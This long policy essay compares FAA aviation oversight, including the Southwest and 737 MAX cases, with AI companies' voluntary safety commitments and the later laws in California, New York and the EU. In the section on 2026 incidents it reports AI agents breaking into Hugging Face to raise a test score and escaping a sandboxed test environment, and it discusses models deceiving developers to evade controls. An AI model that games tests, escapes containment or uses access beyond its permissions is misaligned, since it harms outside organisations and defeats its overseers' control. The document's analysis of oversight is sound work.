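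The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA has credited the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and their effects are hard to separate. One important remedy was a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The team promoted it, but the FAA also made it compulsory for airliners. The whole industry took part in the team, so there are no similar American airlines outside it to compare.

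After a crash in 2009 that killed 50 people, American airlines had no comparable disaster for almost 16 years. Then, in January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found from voluntary reports and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data that helicopters had set off collision warnings in airliners near the airport at least once a month from 2011 to 2024. Employees and automatic systems had supplied evidence of the danger, but the FAA had not acted on it and had left the helicopter route in place.

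Mills studied three of the FAA's partnership programmes for the IBM Center for The Business of Government and concluded that they made a worthwhile contribution to safety but should complement conventional regulation rather than replace it. One such programme had helped Southwest Airlines avoid regulation for a time.

### Southwest's overdue inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000. Southwest missed these inspections on 46 aircraft. According to Defense Daily, the FAA alleged that these planes made 59,791 flights in violation of its order between June 2006 and 14 March 2007, when Southwest discovered the lapse.

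Southwest told its main FAA maintenance supervisor the next day. The rules required the aircraft to stay on the ground until they had been inspected, but the supervisor did not enforce this. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) found that the supervisor instead encouraged Southwest to use the voluntary disclosure programme, which would protect it from any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest said it was now complying, but it continued to fly the aircraft. In the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA, the aircraft made 1,451 flights and carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

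The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA's local office and Southwest. The airline's manager for dealing with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the supervisor in that office and had joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving the agency. The supervisor could accept and close a disclosure without anyone else reviewing it. Southwest had violated four safety orders eight times in all since December 2006, yet the FAA kept accepting its disclosures without making sure that it had fixed the underlying problem.

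The FAA also had little independent means of checking. Its inspectors had not reviewed how Southwest complied with safety orders since 1999, and when the airline made its disclosure, they had not carried out 21 important inspections for at least five years. One inspector had raised concerns in 2003 and began to press for a wider review in 2006. After the inspector complained about the airline, the FAA removed the inspector from oversight duties for five months because of an anonymous accusation that was never substantiated, while it only transferred the supervisor to another office.

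Internal FAA reviews had established the supervisor's role by April 2007, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. In March 2008 it proposed a fine of $10.2 million, then its largest ever, according to CBS News' *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures*. Successful Meetings' *Southwest Airlines Charged with Flying Faulty Planes* reported that all but $200,000 was for flights after the airline knew about the missed inspections. That is about $3 per flight before the discovery and almost $7,000 per flight afterwards. The FAA still treated an honest mistake far more leniently than a deliberate violation, but this time it sought a fine despite the airline's disclosure.

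Southwest Airlines (2008) described the inspections as routine and overlapping with others. The airline settled in 2009 for $7.5 million and agreed to pay a further $7.5 million if it failed to make agreed safety improvements. The second payment was a threat to Southwest alone, which it could remove by making the improvements.

The inspector general recommended that a second official review every disclosure and that inspectors check whether airlines had corrected the causes. The FAA agreed to both, but refused to rotate supervisors between airlines and only partly accepted a proposal for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. Congress wrote several of the inspector general's ideas into law in 2012, including a two-year wait before former inspectors could represent an airline they had overseen.

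The Center for Public Integrity's *Broken Government* notes that neither the inspector general nor an outside panel wanted to abolish the partnership programmes. It also reports that an FAA audit found airlines complying with 98% of the safety orders checked. The Southwest case shows that leniency is dangerous if the same official can grant it, overlook a continuing violation and avoid review by anyone else, but it does not show that disclosure usually fails.

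### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates some of the work to the manufacturer. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's certification unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. Its members have to make judgements for the government that may delay their employer's aircraft.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which changed how it handled. The company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first intended it to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 extended it to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated. A false reading from a single sensor could now set it off. That happened repeatedly on a Lion Air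 flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had reason to make the MCAS software seem minor. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft, which would have come to $200 million on an order of 200, if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. The FAA group that decided on pilot training thought MCAS worked only at high speeds, and in 2016 it agreed to Boeing's request to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury later acquitted the more senior pilot of fraud.

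A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that other warnings had also stayed inside the company. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In their guidance, federal regulators assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

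An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across several documents and that FAA staff did not understand the system well enough, so the FAA shared the blame. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after many other countries had done so. China was the first, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

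A pilot who admits a mistake through the reporting programme gains protection. Boeing's authorised employees, by contrast, could expect little reward for bringing the FAA bad news, and some feared they would suffer for it. The collective threat also had little effect, because the immediate gain from avoiding simulator training went to Boeing alone.

### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can override a pilot's commands, and about later changes to them. The FAA must individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers within the agency. It can fine managers who interfere with their work. Before delegating important decisions about a new design feature, it must check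 the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

The law also led to a review of Boeing's safety culture by 24 experts, who interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024 they reported a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees understood, and found that employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. A law that orders a company to pass on information still depends on somebody inside the company being willing to speak.

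The FAA was more directly involved in certifying the next version, the MAX-7. It said in August 2026 that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical areas, and that the process had taken almost a decade.

The FAA has meanwhile returned a different task to Boeing, the final check that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. The agency had taken this over for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months the FAA found that production quality was similar whoever had issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for all of these aircraft. Alternating weeks gave the FAA a better comparison than a before-and-after test, but because Boeing knew it was being tested, the results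 cannot show how it will behave when the FAA pays less attention.

### A limit on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA's inspections and found that Boeing's safety management system, then voluntary, was inadequate. The FAA has since made such systems compulsory for manufacturers.

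The FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected and repaired them. It then refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX, a step that Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024) called unprecedented in *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. Boeing could build no more than 38 a month, and the FAA (2024) said the limit would stay until the agency was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems.

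The agency could have gone further by suspending Boeing's permission to build aircraft. But Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, so closing Boeing's factories would have hurt airlines, suppliers and workers everywhere. A company in that position can reasonably doubt that the government would close it. The production limit was a severe sanction that the FAA could use, because Boeing kept working while it repaired its system. It sits just below closure in the enforcement pyramid.

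The production limit could also cost Boeing much more than a fine. If each aircraft brings in $50 million, a limit that keeps Boeing from building five more a month delays $250 million of revenue every month. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million, about 6% of the price of one such aircraft, for violations that included some connected with the door plug. Another advantage of the limit over a fine was that Boeing could end it only by showing inspectors that its factories had improved.

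The effect of the FAA's production limit is harder to measure. In 2024, according to Newsday, investigations and a strike kept production well below the limit, so the limit itself had little effect on Boeing that year. It began to matter more in 2025, when the company was ready to build faster. That October, after inspecting the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month, as Yamat and Funk (2025) reported. In May 2026 Boeing completed an FAA review that cleared the way for 47 a month, according to AviationPros.

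By October Boeing was still struggling to raise 737 MAX production from 42 to 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough (Khaleej Times, *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results*, 2026). It now expects to reach a stable 47 in 2027 and 52 late that year. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025 (Centre for Aviation, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, 2026). That is the company's own figure, and new managers, the strike and slower production may all have contributed to the improvement.

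The FAA still influences how fast Boeing grows. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in late November a new MAX production line in Everett, Washington, could not deliver aircraft until an FAA audit ended. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 a month at its older factory in nearby Renton. Ortberg said in May that this was impossible with the company's current safety and quality processes, so it needed the extra line.

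## AI companies' voluntary commitments and how far they were kept, 2023-2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop AI safely. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. When the first seven signed, no American agency had power over AI models comparable to the FAA's power to ground Boeing's 737 MAX and limit how many the company built.

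### What the companies promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the eight White House commitments in detail. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (known in the industry as red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research harms to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

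The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Regulation seemed likely. A White House fact sheet from September 2023 described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action", and President Biden soon issued an executive order with some mandatory requirements. But officials presented the promises as a step towards regulation rather than a way to avoid it. If companies thought regulation was coming anyway, the prospect of it gave them little reason to keep the promises.

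At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached that level. If it could not bring the risk back below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The European Union approved its binding AI Act in the same week, but the Seoul promises carried no penalty.

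Each signatory also promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders could easily check whether a framework existed. By late 2025, eight of the twenty companies had not published one, including all three from China.

### Which promises they kept

Wang and colleagues measured compliance with the White House commitments by turning the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answering them for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

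The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
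| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Describing what a model can do also advertises it, so a company would probably have kept the first promise anyway. In the inequality, its saving from defection, *c*, is negative. Protecting model weights from theft costs money, and customers cannot see the result. Companies scored an average of 17% on that commitment, and 11 scored zero.

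These scores may understate compliance, because companies received no credit for anything they did not make public. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Nobody had scored the same companies before July 2023, so the scores cannot be used to measure how much the promises changed their behaviour. A company may have kept a promise by continuing what it was already doing.

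Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frontier safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, comparing them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These grades measure how good the commitments are, not whether companies keep them. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them.

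Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores might be natural for a young industry, but they calculated that a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded eight AI companies on both their policies and their conduct. Eight experts scored them on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI and two other Chinese developers received a D. The institute wrote that xAI and Meta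 had frameworks but no commitments on monitoring and controlling their models. Letter grades depend heavily on what the graders value, and this institute favours stricter regulation. Still, its ranking of the American companies is close to the one Wang and colleagues obtained with a more mechanical method.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The six companies with the highest scores on the White House commitments all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they made those commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

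The Forum's six members were the first seven signatories except Inflection, which scored 37%, so Forum membership and early signing overlap almost completely in these data. The members were also among the largest developers, with the most staff to carry out safety work and write about it. The Forum may have raised its members' standards, or it may have attracted companies whose standards were already higher.

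The Forum publishes technical reports on how to implement a safety framework and gives members a way to share information about risks. It does not inspect, grade or fine members, and neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments gave it a role in enforcement. INPO, by contrast, inspects and grades its members and is backed by the nuclear industry's insurer.

Competition law also limits what the Forum's members can agree among themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants frontier developers to coordinate on how fast they improve their models, but he notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. If the members agreed on their own to release new models more slowly, a court might well treat them as a cartel.

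### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and releases its most capable models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

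This clause protects a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. It also fits Chester Bowles's view that most firms need some assurance that others are complying. But the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 10, 9 and 4 on some scale. If the first two adopted this clause, both could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

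Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. They also objected that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and made them voluntary.

Anthropic's change went further. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry and, in an appendix, sets out commitments that relate to competitors.

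The earlier promise was never absolute, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It has revised the policy more often lately, with four versions in the first 29 months and five between February and July 2026, according to its published list of versions and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of these revisions may be minor, but a policy that Anthropic can rewrite every few weeks constrains the company only weakly.

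Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which it promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. It is hard to say whether the new policy is consistent with that promise, because each company defines for itself which risks are intolerable.

Amodei's essays explain why Anthropic does not want to halt AI development on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, although its lead also speeds up the whole field. He also argues that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. On this view, a company that paused alone would lose much of its influence over the others without making AI development as a whole much safer.

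The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, rejected this defence in a public statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," it said. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories objected to the February revision and accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its promises. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to advance faster.

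The Center for AI Safety's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the centre points out that Anthropic has warned this could lead to a loss of human control, yet told investors that its faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". The centre adds that Anthropic's leaders pay for most AI safety work, and that this discourages other safety groups from criticising the company.

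In October, Amodei had answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces both sides. Amodei listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or slowed it down, such as refusing to sell to Chinese companies and delaying the release of its Mythos model. The critics' evidence about the policy is strong, because anyone can compare the versions. Their broader claim that Anthropic is unsafe is harder to judge. Several of the scores above put Anthropic at or near the top, but it could be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

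### New promises after the hacking incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic also made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

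That September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. This would raise *d*, the chance of detection in the inequality, and could fix the worst weakness of the earlier promises, which outsiders had to judge from whatever a company chose to publish. OpenAI made the same promise, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither company has given evaluators the full access it described, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Oil companies had the same worry about an inspectorate staffed by competitors.

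Evaluators have learned things the public could not. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour and to have both an internal team and an independent auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of the board would receive the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

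The outside audit improves on the 2023 commitments, which created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Responsible Care members had independent auditors from 2005, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents. Some important developers are also missing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

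Anthropic announced its most burdensome measures on 30 November. It had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and withhold some new models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

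Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would equal about half of it. The effect on the company's overall speed is smaller. If it worked twice as fast as the year before but lost six full weeks of progress, it would still make about 77% more progress over the year.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, and the blogger accepts that some delay took place because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is an individual threat, but it comes from securities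 law, which punishes Anthropic for misleading investors rather than for training a model too soon.

This delay happened, unlike the pause Anthropic promised in 2023. But outsiders could tell in advance from the 2023 policy what would make the company stop, while the November 2026 measures commit it to very little in future. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments and said self-regulation was not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

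### Did the threat of regulation make the difference?

The main commitments weakened after federal regulation became less likely in 2025. Companies became more cautious again in 2026, when regulation was back under discussion. This sequence appears to fit the theory that the threat of regulation keeps companies to voluntary standards.

| Date | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | The Biden administration says it is moving urgently to regulate | Fifteen companies make the White House commitments, and Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
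| May 2024 | The EU approves its AI Act | Companies make the Seoul commitments |
| 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's order, and an attempt to block state AI laws follows | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals |
| February 2026 | There is still no federal law on frontier models | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach and pauses training |
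| August 2026 | The White House meets developers about rules for frontier models | Meta discloses a similar incident |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects new rules and signs the voluntary accord | Anthropic promises access for evaluators, and OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 2026 | Midterm elections | Anthropic announces its delays |

The promises could instead have weakened because they became more expensive to keep. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that this was about to change. If a promise to stop could block a product worth $5 billion, a 1% chance of having to stop this year gives the promise an expected cost of $50 million. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is $2.5 billion, and a company might abandon the promise even if the threat of regulation had stayed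 the same.

The threat of regulation remained in some places even as the US federal government lost interest. The European Union already had its AI Act, and California and New York passed their own laws. All three laws built on the companies' own frameworks. A company that expected to be bound by them had less reason to keep a separate voluntary promise, or more reason to write one it could safely be held to.

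The hacking incidents explain the companies' caution in 2026 just as well as the threat of regulation does. OpenAI paused its training before the White House meeting on frontier rules in early August. Nolan (2026) describes that meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would regulate. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the president was still dismissing talk of AI's dangers as a "hoax" in September. Experts quoted there suggested that the companies also wanted to influence the coming elections and reassure investors before selling shares. Employees added to the pressure by signing a petition for a slower pace.

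Eight days before the midterm elections of 3 November, Anthropic's share filing disclosed the decision to delay, so the company cannot have been reacting to the results, though it may have been anticipating them. Amodei was also asking for binding laws. A company trying only to prevent regulation would be unlikely to do that, but it might if it expected regulation anyway and hoped to shape it.

There are too few cases to separate these influences. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and in the United States they all face the same federal government, so there is no unthreatened group to compare them with. The incidents, the share sale and the renewed interest in regulation also came within about five months of one another. Their effects would be easier to separate if one of these pressures eased while the others remained. For example, if Congress lost interest again and Anthropic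 still kept delaying its models for safety, the threat of regulation would look less important.

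## The laws and investigations that now stand behind AI commitments

No AI law allowed anyone to punish the first seven companies for breaking their 2023 promises to the White House. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force that covered many of the same subjects, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating AI companies under a much older consumer protection law.

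### California: companies must follow their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish and comply with a frontier safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using models internally. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

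The company decides what to promise on each subject, and the state can then punish it for breaking the promise. This arrangement is similar to Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", except that California officials do not have to approve the framework first. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that ignores its framework, fails to publish a required document, does not report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. SB 53 does not give anyone the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

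The threshold is a number of computing operations, so the law might not cover a very capable model if a company learns to train it with less computing. Anticipating this, the legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

SB 53 also gives officials no right to inspect a developer or test its models. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that an earlier bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, included outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and SB 53 left the audits out. Wiener thinks they could return under the next governor.

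The attorney general can investigate a suspected violation but depends on others to reveal it. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days. They may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection could matter more than the required reports. At Peach Bottom, contractors working beside the operators exposed misconduct that two sets of inspectors had missed.

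The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. An incident usually counts only if it injures or kills someone or causes a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. To count, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The hacking incidents of 2026 show how much this definition leaves out. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Anthropic's model reached three outside organisations because a testing partner had mistakenly given it real internet access. The model did not have to deceive Anthropic to reach them, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report those incidents to California. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. That comes closer to the definition,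 but OpenAI could still argue that it was not deception.

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. Outsiders can see little of what the state receives, because incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised summaries are due from January 2027.

### New York: a similar law with a permanent office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

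The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter in other ways. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its running costs. California has not set up an equivalent office. Börzel counts money and staff among the things a government needs to make a threat of regulation credible.

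Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement has to cover only basic matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the office has no stated power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year.

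The office also has no explicit right to inspect companies or test models. But it can write rules that require companies to disclose more, such as what they learned after an incident, and these rules don't need a new vote in the New York legislature.

### The European Union: a voluntary code and a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI companies and offers them a voluntary way to comply. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model counts among the most advanced if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold.

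The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how a company can comply with the EU AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company may decline to sign, but it must then show another adequate way of complying, according to AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission declared in August 2025 that the code meets the Act's requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Signatories therefore have some assurance that following the code will be enough.

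Suppose following the code costs a company €20 million a year, while devising and defending its own method would cost €30 million. The company saves €10 million by signing. Without the legal duty, it could save the whole €20 million by refusing to sign and doing nothing. European car makers had no such duty before 2009.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. This gives companies another reason to sign. But if the Commission trusts companies just for signing, as American safety inspectors seem to have trusted members of Responsible Care, it will weaken the threat that keeps companies to the code.

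### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the company to reduce a risk. Its evaluators may include independent experts, and they can request access to source code. Its most severe powers are to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market, or recall it. These steps resemble an enforcement pyramid, and the measures at the top are much more severe than any in the two state laws.

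During these talks, a company may offer to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding. Short and Toffel found that American companies often failed to keep promises they had made under threat. A binding commitment would at least let the Commission punish a company that broke it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that withholds information or access to its model faces the same maximum fine.

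The AI Office may struggle to use all these powers. It was adding 38 staff when enforcement began, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and employees of AI companies can confidentially report violations to it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself without having to rely on the companies' results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

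### The first European investigation

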